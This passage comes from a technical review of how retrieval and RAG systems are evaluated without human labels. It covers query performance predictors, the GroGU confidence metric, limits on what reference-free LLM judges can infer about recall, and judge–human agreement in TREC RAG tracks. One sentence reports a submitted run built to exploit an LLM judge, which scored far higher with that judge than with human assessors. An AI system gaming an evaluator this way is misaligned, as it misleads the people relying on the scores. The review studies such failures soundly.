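Roitero tried combining the methods because they made partly different errors. Averaging their scores or using voting schemes usually did significantly worse than the best single methods. A regression model trained on earlier collections worked better, predicting a system's average precision on a single topic more accurately than any one method did. It did not beat the best single methods at ranking whole systems, but it is a safer choice because nobody knows in advance which method will be best on a new collection.

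Roitero also combined the random-label scores with scores from human labels. With human labels for about a fifth of the topics, tau reached 0.8 to 0.9 on two collections. Most of this agreement came from the human labels, because adding random-label scores for the other topics did only slightly better than using a random set of labelled topics alone.

Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, propose a more modest use. They wanted to give participants in NTCIR, a Japan-based evaluation series, a "system ranking forecast" before the assessors started work. Errors in a forecast do less harm because human labels will soon replace the forecast.

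### Predicting which queries will go badly

Query performance prediction estimates how well a retriever has handled one query. It needs only one system, which can rephrase the query or ask the user for more detail when the estimate is low.

The clarity score compares the words in the top results with those in the whole collection:

clarity(q) = sum over words w of P(w|q) × log2(P(w|q) / P(w|C))

P(w|q) is the word's share of the text in the top results, weighted toward the results that match the query best, and P(w|C) is its share of the text in the collection. Suppose a collection has only three words, where "bridge" and "corrosion" each make up 25% of the text and "council" makes up 50%. In the top results, "bridge" makes up 50% and the other two make up 25% each. Clarity is 0.5 × log2(2) + 0.25 × log2(1) + 0.25 × log2(0.5) = 0.25. If the results had the same mix of words as the collection,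 clarity would be 0, a sign that the query had not picked out a particular subject.

Normalised query commitment (NQC) uses the spread of the retrieval scores:

NQC(q) = sqrt((1/k) × sum over the top k results of (s_i − m)²) / |s_C|

Here s_i is the score of result i, m is the mean of the top k scores, and s_C is the score the retriever would give the whole collection if it were one long document. Dividing by s_C makes queries easier to compare. If the top four scores are 8, 8, 4 and 4 and s_C is 5, the standard deviation is 2 and NQC is 0.40. With scores of 6.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 5.5, the mean is the same but NQC is 0.10. A wide spread suggests that the retriever has separated some documents clearly from the rest.

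Neither formula measures whether the results answer the question. If a query is about another kind of bridge but the retriever returns documents about the card game, those documents may share a distinctive vocabulary and a few may score far above the others. Clarity and NQC would then both be high, although every result is irrelevant.

According to Roitero, the best predictors have a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 with a query's actual difficulty. Roitero also used the methods for ranking systems to predict the average precision of all systems on each topic. The best variant for most collections, which counts how often a system's documents appear in other systems' results, had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 on five test sets. A low estimate was a useful warning because, with few exceptions, the topics in the lowest predicted quarter were hard. However, some hard topics had higher estimates.

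### Neural retrievers and RAG

How well these predictors work depends on the retriever. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) tested several with BM25 and with SPLADE, a neural retriever that learns how much weight to give each word. NQC's Pearson correlations with nDCG included 0.35, 0.30 and one value close to zero. On one collection, simple features such as a document's BM25 score predicted BM25's performance better than NQC and similar predictors did, but predicted SPLADE's performance worse. A predictor that worked with a team's old retriever may therefore not work with a new one.

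RAG adds another difficulty because a model may search several times before it answers. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) applies predictors to two such systems, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. One predictor is NQC over the top 100 results. Another is the score of the top result, since a neural retriever's scores can reflect relevance more accurately. A third measures how much space the query and its top results occupy when the retriever represents them as vectors. The study relates answer quality only to the prediction for the first search, so a later search could improve the answer without changing the prediction.

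*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes predicting the quality of the final answer from predicting how much the retrieved documents improve it over an answer written without them. On Natural Questions, combining several kinds of predictors gave the most accurate estimates, including measures of document quality and readability that do not depend on the query.

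### Scoring passages by the generator's confidence

In January 2026, Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, proposed Grounding Generation Utility, or GroGU. It scores retrieved documents D by how much they raise the confidence of the language model that writes the answer:

GroGU(q, D) = confidence(answer with D) − confidence(answer without D)

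Confidence comes from entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If p_j is the probability of token j, then:

H = −sum over j of p_j × log(p_j)

Low entropy means high confidence. Many tokens, such as those in "the bridge closed because of", are easy to predict with or without a document. Hua and colleagues therefore generate the answer with the documents, then recompute each token's entropy without them. The key tokens are those whose entropy changes by more than a set threshold or, if there are none, those with the highest entropy. Confidence is minus the average entropy of the key tokens. The second term of GroGU is the same for every set of documents, so it cancels when an evaluator compares sets on one question.

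The first test compared a passage known to contain the answer with two that did not. One was a distractor, the passage the retriever ranked highest among those without the answer, and the other was chosen at random. The table shows how often the passage with the answer had the higher GroGU score. SQuAD is another question-answering dataset.

| Generator | Natural Questions, against distractor | Natural Questions, against random | SQuAD, against distractor | SQuAD, against random |
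|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 83.2% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 82.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

In another test, each generator received ten passages, with the right one placed first, fifth or last. Choosing the order with the highest GroGU score raised Qwen's accuracy from 66.0% with a random order to 69.3%, and Phi's from 72.9% to 74.7%. Orders chosen with the other model's scores gave almost no improvement. GroGU measures how useful a context is to a particular model, which a relevance label cannot do. The scores may no longer hold if a team changes its generator.

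### When the generator is confidently wrong

Suppose that, without any passage, a model gives equal probability to corrosion and flooding as the cause of the bridge's closure, so the entropy at that word is 1 bit. With P1, the passage about corrosion, the model gives corrosion a probability of 0.9 and flooding 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A passage that falsely attributes the closure to flooding could reverse the two probabilities. The entropy would still be 0.47 bits, so both passages would get the same score.

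A relevant passage could even lower the score. A model given only passages about corrosion may assign a high probability to that cause. Adding P5, on the ship strike, would improve the evidence but could split the probability between two causes. A correct passage would also lower the score if it reduced the model's confidence in a wrong answer learned in training without making it confident in the right one.

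Hua and colleagues did not directly test confidently wrong answers. The closest evidence in the table is that on Natural Questions, the passage with the answer did not score higher than the distractor 22% of the time for Phi and 18% for Qwen. These rates do not measure how often the distractor led to a wrong answer, but they are too high to use GroGU to confirm that a passage contains the evidence.

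### Tuning without labels

A signal that is wrong on some questions can still help improve a system if it is right more often than not. Hua and colleagues used GroGU to train a query rewriter, which turns a follow-up such as "when did it close?" into a query that makes sense on its own. They took several rewrites of a question, retrieved ten documents for each, and computed GroGU. They then trained the rewriter to prefer the highest-scoring rewrites to the lowest-scoring ones.

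They checked the result against human labels, using the mean reciprocal rank of the right passage, which is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On QReCC, a set of conversational questions, a rewriter based on Qwen raised BM25's score from 0.277 to 0.459. Training on randomly chosen rewrites raised it only to 0.324, so GroGU's selection accounted for most of the gain. A similar method that used labelled passages reached 0.500. Across all the tests, answer accuracy rose by up to 9.4 percentage points.

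Rankings can also help to tune one component against another. Many search engines use a fast filter to pick candidates for a slower, more accurate ranker. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015), in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, calculate the most that the filter could lower the score by finding the set of relevance labels that would make the filtered ranking look worst compared with the full one. Rank-biased precision, for example, gives a relevant document at rank i a credit of (1 − p) × p^(i−1). With p = 0.8, a filter that removes the documents the ranker would have placed 4th and 7th can lower the score by at most 0.2 × (0.8³ + 0.8⁶) = 0.155.

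They checked this on 50 labelled queries with 31 filters, each at nine depths. Average precision tended to be lower when the calculated loss was larger. A team can therefore use the method on thousands of unlabelled queries to find the ones a filter harms most. But the method measures loss against the full ranking, so it cannot reveal a relevant document that the ranker itself places too low.

Using agreement as a substitute for recall is riskier. In *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) compared 16 retrieval settings for a system that extracts facts from companies' sustainability reports. They assumed that a report contained a fact if at least half of the settings led to an answer, and scored each setting by the share of those facts for which it led to an answer. The scores ranged from 68% to 95%.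 They acknowledge that this method favours settings that agree with the majority, so a setting gets no credit for a fact that only it finds.

They also had three language models check 15 of the supposed facts against passages from the original reports. At least two models agreed on 12 of them, and for 8 of those they agreed that the report did not disclose the fact. The models read only selected passages, and 15 cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, a setting could evidently raise its "recall" by producing answers to questions that the reports do not answer. Scores like these can help a team decide which settings to examine first, but the team needs checked answers to choose a setting for accuracy.

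## Can a judge notice what was not retrieved?

A judge that sees only the question and the returned passages can credit evidence that a gold answer omits. Supporters of reference-based measures object that such a judge cannot measure recall, because recall depends on passages it never reads. Supporters of reference-free measures reply that a capable model can work out from the question what an answer needs and notice when the passages lack it. The objection is easy to prove, but how well the reply holds up depends on the question and on what the judge already knows.

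### Why no such score can equal recall

Let f(q, L) be any score computed from a question q and the list L that one system returned. Suppose a retriever returns the same list from two collections, and one collection holds more relevant passages outside the list. Recall then differs between the collections, but f gives the same score for both because its inputs are the same. As a measure of recall, that score must be wrong for at least one collection.

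List B in the bridge example contains three relevant passages, P2, P4 and P5. The collection holds two more, P1 and P3, so B's recall is 3/5 = 0.60. If P1 and P3 were replaced with irrelevant passages that the retriever also ranks below its top five, it would return the same list, but recall would be 3/3 = 1.00. Any single score for list B is off by at least 0.20 in one of the two cases, and only a score of 0.80 keeps the error that small in both. If the first collection held 30 relevant passages instead of five, recall there would be 0.10, and any single score would be off by at least 0.45 in one of the cases.

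A better model does not escape the proof. Nor does a judge whose output varies from run to run, since its average score would still be the same for both collections. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, make the general point about LLM judges: however capable a judge is, its input cannot help it tell two cases apart if that input is the same in both. They trace this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If X is the fact of interest, Y is what the judge reads and Z is its verdict, and Z depends on X only through Y, then:

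I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The verdict cannot contain more information about X than the judge's input does.

The proof does not apply to precision or sufficiency, because both depend only on the question and the returned passages. It also does not rule out a score that tracks recall on average. If lists that seem incomplete usually come from retrievers that missed something, a judge's score could correlate well with recall over many questions and still be wrong about particular ones.

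### What a judge can infer

A judge can find some gaps without a gold answer by checking the results against the question. For example, the user asked what replaced the bridge, and List A has nothing on that.

The missing ferry in list B is harder to notice. Question-derived coverage is 1.00 without it, while recall against the gold answer is 0.75. A judge with knowledge of how cities handle long closures might add a sub-question about temporary replacements, which would lower coverage to 0.75. The two scores would then agree, but only because there was a ferry to find. If the city had made no temporary arrangement, the same sub-question would still lower coverage to 0.75, penalizing the retriever for not finding a replacement that didn't exist.

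The passages can also contain clues about what is missing. If P4 mentioned that the new bridge had ended the ferry service, a judge could infer that there was a ferry and notice that the list contains nothing more about it. A judge has such clues only when the retrieved text happens to refer to the missing material.

Another reply is that recall often matters less than the proof suggests. Someone who asks when the bridge closed needs only one passage with the date. Even for the full bridge question, list B loses recall for omitting P1, although P2 already reports the corrosion. Sufficiency is closer to what such a user needs, and a judge can assess it from the list.

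The proof also applies when the judge has a gold answer. If a fixed reference g is added to the inputs, f(q, L, g) still cannot change when the collection gains a relevant passage that g does not mention. The ship strike example has the same problem. Recall against a gold answer is exact only for the facts that its writer listed.

The reference adds information that the judge lacks, because its writer had read documents that the retriever may have missed. CRUX measures such gaps with sub-questions that a model writes from human summaries of known articles. On Multi-News, passages from the best pipeline that Ju and colleagues tested answered 56% of the sub-questions, and those from BM25 answered 39%. Because the sub-questions come from the summaries, unanswered ones count against the retriever even if nothing in its passages hints at them. However, CRUX treats every document outside the summarised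 set as irrelevant, so it can overlook relevant passages elsewhere in its collection of about 500,000.

### Recovering part of the denominator

An evaluator can learn about missed passages by looking outside the system's own list. One way is to pool the results of several systems and have a judge label them. Lists A and B together contain four of the five relevant passages, so B's recall against this pool is 3/4 = 0.75, while its true recall is 0.60. If the labels are correct, pooled recall is an upper limit on true recall, because the pool cannot contain more relevant passages than exist. Pooling A and B cannot reveal P3, which is in neither list.

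The overlap between lists gives a rough idea of how much remains unseen. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, making a second catch, and counting how many of those already have marks. The same formula applies to relevant passages:

estimated total = (relevant in A × relevant in B) / (relevant in both)

Each bridge list has three relevant passages, and two of them appear in both lists, so the estimate is (3 × 3)/2 = 4.5. This is close to the true total of five, but the formula assumes the two retrievers find passages independently. Real retrievers tend to find the same easy passages and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

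The other way is to search deeper, for example by labelling a retriever's top 100 results when the language model will receive only five. Ju, Yang and colleagues did something similar to build SCOPE, their training set for retrievers. Their source data recorded only which documents users had clicked, so documents relevant to particular sub-questions were left unlabelled. They collected the top 100 BM25 results for each query for a model to label. This finds many documents that nobody clicked, but BM25 may rank a relevant document below 100 if it shares few words with the query.

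A different kind of retriever, or a separate search for each sub-question, might find some of those documents. A search for "temporary ferry" would probably return P3, but someone would first have to think of searching for a ferry. Documents that every search misses are still left out of the denominator. The resulting measure also needs labels for passages that the system did not return, so it is no longer strictly reference-free.

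### How accurate sufficiency verdicts are

The proof does not cover sufficiency, so the accuracy of a sufficiency judge has to be measured by experiment. *Sufficient Context* uses a test of 115 questions with retrieved text, drawn from four question-answering datasets. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult, for instance by adding text that was closely related to the question but did not answer it. People labelled each case without using the gold answer. The researchers then compared three judges that also worked without the gold answer and two methods that used it.

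| Method | Uses the gold answer | Accuracy | Insufficient text accepted | Sufficient text rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 4 of 53 | 4 of 62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 7 of 53 | 8 of 62 |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge model | No | 87.8% | 10 of 53 | 4 of 62 |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that checks whether the text implies the gold answer | Yes | 82.6% | 3 of 53 | 17 of 62 |
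| Search for the gold answer's words | Yes | 80.9% | 7 of 53 | 15 of 62 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall. By these counts, most of the errors made by the two methods with the gold answer were rejections of text that people considered sufficient. One reason is that a text may support an answer other than the gold one. If two people share a name, for example, the gold answer may be about one of them and the retrieved text about the other. TRUE-NLI accepted text that lacked an answer slightly less often than Gemini did, and this is the error that hides a retrieval failure.

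This is good evidence that a judge can recognise when passages fail to answer a question. It doesn't show that gold answers are unhelpful, because the methods that used them were an older, smaller model and a string search. Nobody tested whether Gemini's verdicts improved when it had the gold answer. The judge made eight errors in 115 cases, so its true accuracy could be several points above or below the measured 93%.

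The judge may also be less reliable on questions that combine several facts. The researchers tested it on Musique, a dataset in which each answer requires two to four linked facts, using questions that the dataset's makers classed as answerable and the 20 snippets supplied for each. The judge labelled the text insufficient for 55.4% of these questions. The snippets for some questions may lack a needed fact, cutting the text at 6,000 tokens may have removed a few snippets, or the judge may have been too strict. The 115 labelled cases included some multi-step questions but none from Musique, so they do not show which explanation is right.

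A system can still answer correctly after an "insufficient" verdict. Large models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some answers in training, guessed others when there were only two options, and sometimes supplied one missing step.

### Hiding the gold answer from the judge

A more direct test would use the same passages and labels and change only whether the judge has the gold answer. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *HYPER* while testing a retrieval method of the same name. The method guesses an answer, then writes one query for evidence that supports the guess, one for evidence that separates it from the alternatives, and one about the main clues in the question.

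The comparison used all 1,273 test questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote any extra queries, and each method returned up to 15 passages. In the main evaluation, GPT-4.1 received the question, the options, the gold answer and the passages. It labelled the passages as entailing the gold answer, as useful but one step short of it, or as not useful. In a second evaluation, a judge without the gold answer chose the option that the passages supported best, or "unsure", and used the same three labels to rate how well the passages supported that option. The table combines the first two labels.

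| Retrieval method | Useful, judged with the gold answer | Useful, judged without it |
|---|---|---|
| The question as a single query | 30.0% | 39.9% |
| Three paraphrases of the question | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| HYPER | 83.2% | 91.1% |

All three methods scored 8 to 12 points higher without the gold answer, but their order stayed the same. Chang and colleagues explain that a passage can be useful for the option it supports even when that option is wrong.

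Overall agreement understates the difference between the two versions of the judge. For HYPER's passages, they agreed on 88.8% of questions, but kappa was only 0.505. The agreement and the rates in the table imply that on about 9.6% of questions, the judge without the gold answer accepted passages that the other version rejected, and on about 1.7% the reverse happened. The version with the gold answer rejected 16.8% of HYPER's results in total, so a team using the judge without the gold answer would have missed more than half of these failures.

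The strongest label was much more trustworthy than the middle one. When the judge without the gold answer labeled HYPER's passages as entailing an option, that option was correct 98.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% when it labeled the passages useful but incomplete. Teams that use such a judge could therefore count only the strongest label, though this would reject some helpful passages.

Labels given with the gold answer can also be wrong, so the researchers checked them in two ways. First, two of the researchers labelled 60 sets of passages by hand. Their kappa with each other on whether a set was useful was 0.93, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.73. Second, a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, labelled 23,620 sets with the gold answer and reached a kappa of 0.84 with GPT-4.1. These checks support the labels that used the gold answer, but they do not test whether a newer model would narrow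 the gap when the answer is hidden.

The medical questions also favour a judge without a reference. Each has one correct option, the judge can read all the options, and strong models know the subject well. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly with no retrieval. The test measures whether passages support the right answer, and it gives little evidence of whether a judge would notice a missing fact when an answer needs four and the passages contain only three.

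### When the judge does not know the answer

If a judge fills gaps from its own knowledge, it should do worse on questions it cannot answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*, using generated answers rather than retrieved passages. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with gold answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers excluded the 14% of cases without a clear verdict.

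Five of the models then judged the answers, with and without a human-written gold answer. These models had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered correctly, human reference | Had answered incorrectly, no reference | Had answered incorrectly, human reference |
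|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 (34 billion) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that a judge had answered incorrectly, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. A human reference raised kappa by at least 0.47 for every judge. With a reference, the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

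Letting the judge write its own reference did not help. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two on questions it had failed, kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with a human one. The same can happen with measures in which a model first lists what a complete answer should contain. If the model is wrong about the subject, its list will be wrong too, and a good retriever will lose points for not matching it.

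The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the researchers deliberately put errors into the reference. References can also contain accidental errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers GPT-4 had supplied for the existing benchmark were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

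These results do not transfer directly to retrieval, because the judges had no documents to consult. A judge of passages can find the answer in a good passage, so it should be better at recognising evidence that is present than the table suggests. When evidence is missing, the passages help less, and the judge again has to rely on its own knowledge.

### Newer tests of the judge's input

The five judges in *No Free Labels* are now old, and current models can answer many more questions. But a judge's input still mattered a great deal in tests from 2026. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, an LLM judge's scores correlated with expert grades at 0.204 when the judge had no rubric and 0.627 when it had one. A rubric lists what good work should contain, much as nuggets do. Part of the improvement may not be due to the rubric, because someone without financial expertise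 wrote the prompt that asked for quality scores.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source text. Two of the judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On LLM-AggreFact, where the task is to decide whether a source supports a piece of text, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it accepts. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the weakest judge with the source did far better than the best one without it.

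One of their examples resembles a retrieval failure. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not give enough information. In three runs, a judge that read only this reply found no fault with it. When also given the passages, the judge identified one that contained a price range. A retrieval judge would face the same limitation as the judge without passages if the one with the prices had not been retrieved. It could detect that the retrieved passages did not answer the question, but not whether the collection contained an answer.

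A reference helped the judge on questions with a single answer, but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. With a correct reference summary but no article, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it had with neither. Gold answers may also not help with open-ended questions, for the same reason.

Judges without a reference also tend to rate generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judge models, tested on responses to 5,000 prompts, gave ratings that clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses seeming strong when read in isolation. Nothing in list B suggests that a ferry is missing, so a judge of passages could easily overrate the list too.

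### Where the gap is small and where it is large

A judge without a reference should notice missing information almost as well as a judge with one when the question makes clear what information is needed, one passage can supply it, and the judge knows the subject. For example, if the question is "When did the old bridge close?" and no passage gives a date, the gap is obvious. A number in the question can also reveal a gap. If a user asks for the names of the four engineers who inspected the bridge and the passages name three, the judge can tell that one is missing.

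The gap should be largest for questions that ask for every item of some kind. If a user asks for every closure since 1950, a list of three reads just as well as a list of seven. Lawyers who need every document about a contract and medical reviewers who need every trial of a drug have the same difficulty. A judge that knows the subject may recall a famous case that the passages omit, but it cannot do this for a company's internal files or for events after its training.

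It is also hard to notice that an unexpected fact is missing. After reading in P2 that corrosion caused the closure, a judge has no reason to look for a ship strike. A person writing a gold answer may overlook the strike for the same reason, as happened in the bridge example.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

Most of the findings above concern whether passages support an answer or whether an answer is correct. An experimenter could measure how well a judge notices missing evidence by removing evidence and checking whether the score falls.

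CRUX supplies much of what is needed, including the small set of passages that Ju and colleagues picked for each of its 150 queries to answer all the answerable sub-questions. An experimenter could start with this complete set, replace one passage with an irrelevant one of similar length, and give both versions to a judge that has only the query. The same judge would also score them with the list of sub-questions. The result for each removal would be:

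sensitivity = (fall in the judge's score) / (fall in recall of the listed facts)

A sensitivity of 1 means the judge's score fell as much as recall did, and 0 means the score did not change. In the bridge example, P2, P3, P4 and P5 together contain all four facts and answer all three original sub-questions. Removing P3 lowers fact recall from 1.00 to 0.75 but leaves question-derived coverage at 1.00, so sensitivity is 0. Removing P2 instead removes two facts, the corrosion and the date, which lowers fact recall to 0.50. Coverage falls only to 0.67 because P5 still gives a cause, so sensitivity is 0.33/0.50 = 0.67.

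The experiment would need two controls. In one, the experimenter would remove a passage that only repeats facts found elsewhere in the list, to check that the score does not fall whenever a relevant passage is removed. In the other, the missing fact would be absent from the whole collection. A judge that reads only the list would give the same score whether the retriever missed the fact or the collection lacked it, so this control would show how often the judge gives a low score when the retriever missed nothing.

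Results should be reported separately for questions the judge can and cannot answer without documents, and for questions that need one fact and those that need many. A current model may have been trained on the news stories in CRUX, which would make missing facts easier for it to notice than in a private collection. Repeating the test on fictional documents, such as those in RepLiQA, would show how much the judge relies on prior knowledge of the subject to notice missing facts.

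## Do the two kinds of measure rank systems alike?

A judge that overlooks missing evidence can still pick the better of two retrievers if it overrates both by about the same amount. To test this, experimenters usually compute nDCG or recall twice, once from human labels and once from the labels of an LLM judge that reads the question and one passage at a time. They then compare the two rankings of systems. The results therefore apply to relevance grades and provide little evidence about question-derived coverage or sufficiency verdicts.

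### Labels, questions and systems

Two sets of labels can agree on a single passage, on the ranking of systems for a single question, or on the ranking of systems by average score over many questions. Kappa measures agreement on labels, and tau measures agreement on either kind of ranking.

Many labelling errors disappear on the way from labels to average scores. Suppose a judge's score for system s on question q is:

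judge(s, q) = human(s, q) + c(q) + b(s) + e(s, q)

Here c(q) is an error that affects every system equally on question q, b(s) is a consistent bias for or against system s, and e(s, q) is a random error. When an evaluator subtracts one system's average score from another's, c(q) cancels. Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation of the random errors by the square root of n, but any difference in bias between the two systems stays the same as n grows.

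Suppose a judge favours neither of two systems, human labels put them 0.10 apart on every question, and the judge's random error in the difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20. The judge then orders the systems correctly on 69% of single questions. Averaging over 27 questions reduces the standard deviation to 0.20/√27 = 0.038, and the judge orders the averages correctly more than 99% of the time. If the systems were only 0.02 apart, it would order the averages correctly about 70% of the time. Tau can therefore be high when kappa is modest, provided that most systems are far apart and the judge's errors do not favour particular ones.

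Without ties, tau converts easily into the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

share of swapped pairs = (1 − tau)/2

A tau of 0.90 means that 5% of pairs change order, and a tau of 0.50 means that 25% do.

### The 2024 RAG track

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, with GPT-4o as the judge, on the 77 runs that teams submitted to TREC's 2024 RAG track. (A run is one system's results for all the questions.) They used the 27 questions that assessors had labelled entirely by hand. The table gives tau between the ranking of runs from UMBRELA's labels and the ranking from the assessors' labels. For 18 and 9 questions, tau is the average over 100 random samples.

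| Measure | 27 questions | 18 questions | 9 questions | Average for single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.903 | 0.878 | 0.829 |

For nDCG@20, the two sets of labels gave different orders for 5.5% of the pairs of systems, or about 160 of 2,926. On single questions, the figure was 22%. Tau rises with the number of questions, as it should if many of the errors are random. It is also higher for the measures that cover the top 100 passages, probably because each score then depends on more labels.

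Recall can agree this well because UMBRELA labelled the pooled results of all the systems, not just one system's list.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC. They also had assessors correct UMBRELA's labels for 30 other questions. On single questions, tau between the corrected and original labels was 0.718, well above the 0.553 for labels made independently. Some of that increase may have come from assessors accepting UMBRELA's labels. The rankings of whole runs agreed no better than they had with independent labels, with a tau of 0.867.

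### The best systems

Including very weak systems in a comparison inflates a judge's agreement with human labels, because almost any sensible labels will put those systems last. Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the stronger systems in the 2024 track. Without the 15 weakest of 75 systems, it was 0.84. Among the 20 that ranked highest by human labels it was 0.51, and among the top 15 it was 0.56, so the two sets of labels ordered nearly a quarter of the pairs differently. The system ranked first by UMBRELA's labels came fifth by human labels, and the system ranked first by human labels came sixth by UMBRELA's. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels came 28th by human labels, but its makers had built it to exploit an LLM judge.

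These figures matter because researchers usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz also point out that earlier work had already found a high overall tau. Faggioli and colleagues reported one of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and still advised against replacing human assessors.

But tau would fall among the best systems even if the judge were as reliable as a person. Systems near the top have similar scores, so small errors can change their order, and human labels on 27 questions have errors too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance could explain some of the differences. Voorhees's tau of 0.90 between human assessors is not a suitable standard for the top 20, because it came from a full ranking that included weak systems. A fair comparison would calculate tau for the same 20 systems using a second set of human labels for the same questions, but Upadhyay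 and colleagues had neither the money nor the time to collect those labels.

The tau of 0.51 means that a researcher who relied on UMBRELA would often have picked a different winner than the assessors did. But a second group of assessors might have agreed with the first no better than UMBRELA did.

### The 2025 RAG track

The 2025 track used longer questions and several newer models as judges: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. These judges received the reviewed sub-narratives as well as the question. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the judges' combined labels with human labels on 22 narratives and 46 runs. They report close agreement on whole runs but much wider scatter on single narratives.

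The published nDCG@30 scores for each run give a tau of 0.92 over all 46 runs, 0.81 among the 20 best by human labels, and 0.51 among the 10 best. Both sets of labels put the same two systems first and second. The system ranked fourth by human labels came eighth by the other set, and the one ranked ninth came fifth.

The low tau in the top ten is less concerning because it comes from 11 pairs of systems that swapped order, all with human scores less than 0.02 apart. The systems ranked sixth to ninth by human labels were within 0.003 of one another. Human labels on 22 narratives cannot reliably order systems that close. In the whole ranking, 41 pairs swapped order, none more than 0.03 apart by human labels.

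Agreement on individual labels was much poorer. In a separate task, groups submitted their own labels on the same scale of 0 to 4, and the best submissions matched the assessors' grades on only 30% to 34% of passages. The highest kappa was 0.21, from the larger GPT-OSS model with the sub-narratives. GPT-5, also with the sub-narratives, matched 29% and had a kappa of 0.10. An ensemble from the organisers matched 27% and had a kappa of 0.18.

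Raw agreement can be misleading. One submission matched 32% of the labels, close to the best result, but its kappa was 0.00, meaning it did no better than chance.

### Better labels do not always give better rankings

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of judges. Eight teams produced 42 sets of labels for 25 queries from the 2023 Deep Learning track, using models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the much smaller FLAN-T5. Kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, and tau from 0.83 to 0.95.

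The highest kappa came from UMBRELA with GPT-4o, which had a tau of 0.90. The highest tau came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that a team had trained on labels from earlier tracks, although its kappa was only 0.18. Even the labels with a kappa of 0.06 gave a tau of 0.87, far above what random labels achieved in Soboroff's experiments, so they still contained useful information about the systems. But a tau near 0.9 does not prove that a judge labels passages well.

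Kappa also depends on how many grades the evaluator uses. UMBRELA's kappa was 0.29 on the four-grade scale. It rose to 0.42 when Rahmani and colleagues only distinguished grade 0 from the rest, and to 0.40 when they counted grades 2 and 3 as relevant. The team that submitted these labels noted that earlier work had reported kappas of 0.4 to 0.6, and suspected that the 2023 data was harder or noisier. A kappa from one paper is therefore a poor predictor of how the same judge will do on another collection.

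### Comparing judges with individual people

Four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court independently labelled the same 812 pairs of queries and documents for *NormasTCU*. Three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-5-mini and the Brazilian Sabiazinho-4, also served as judges, and their kappas with the auditors' combined labels ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, report that kappa between individual auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, so the auditors agreed with one another more than the models agreed with the combined labels.

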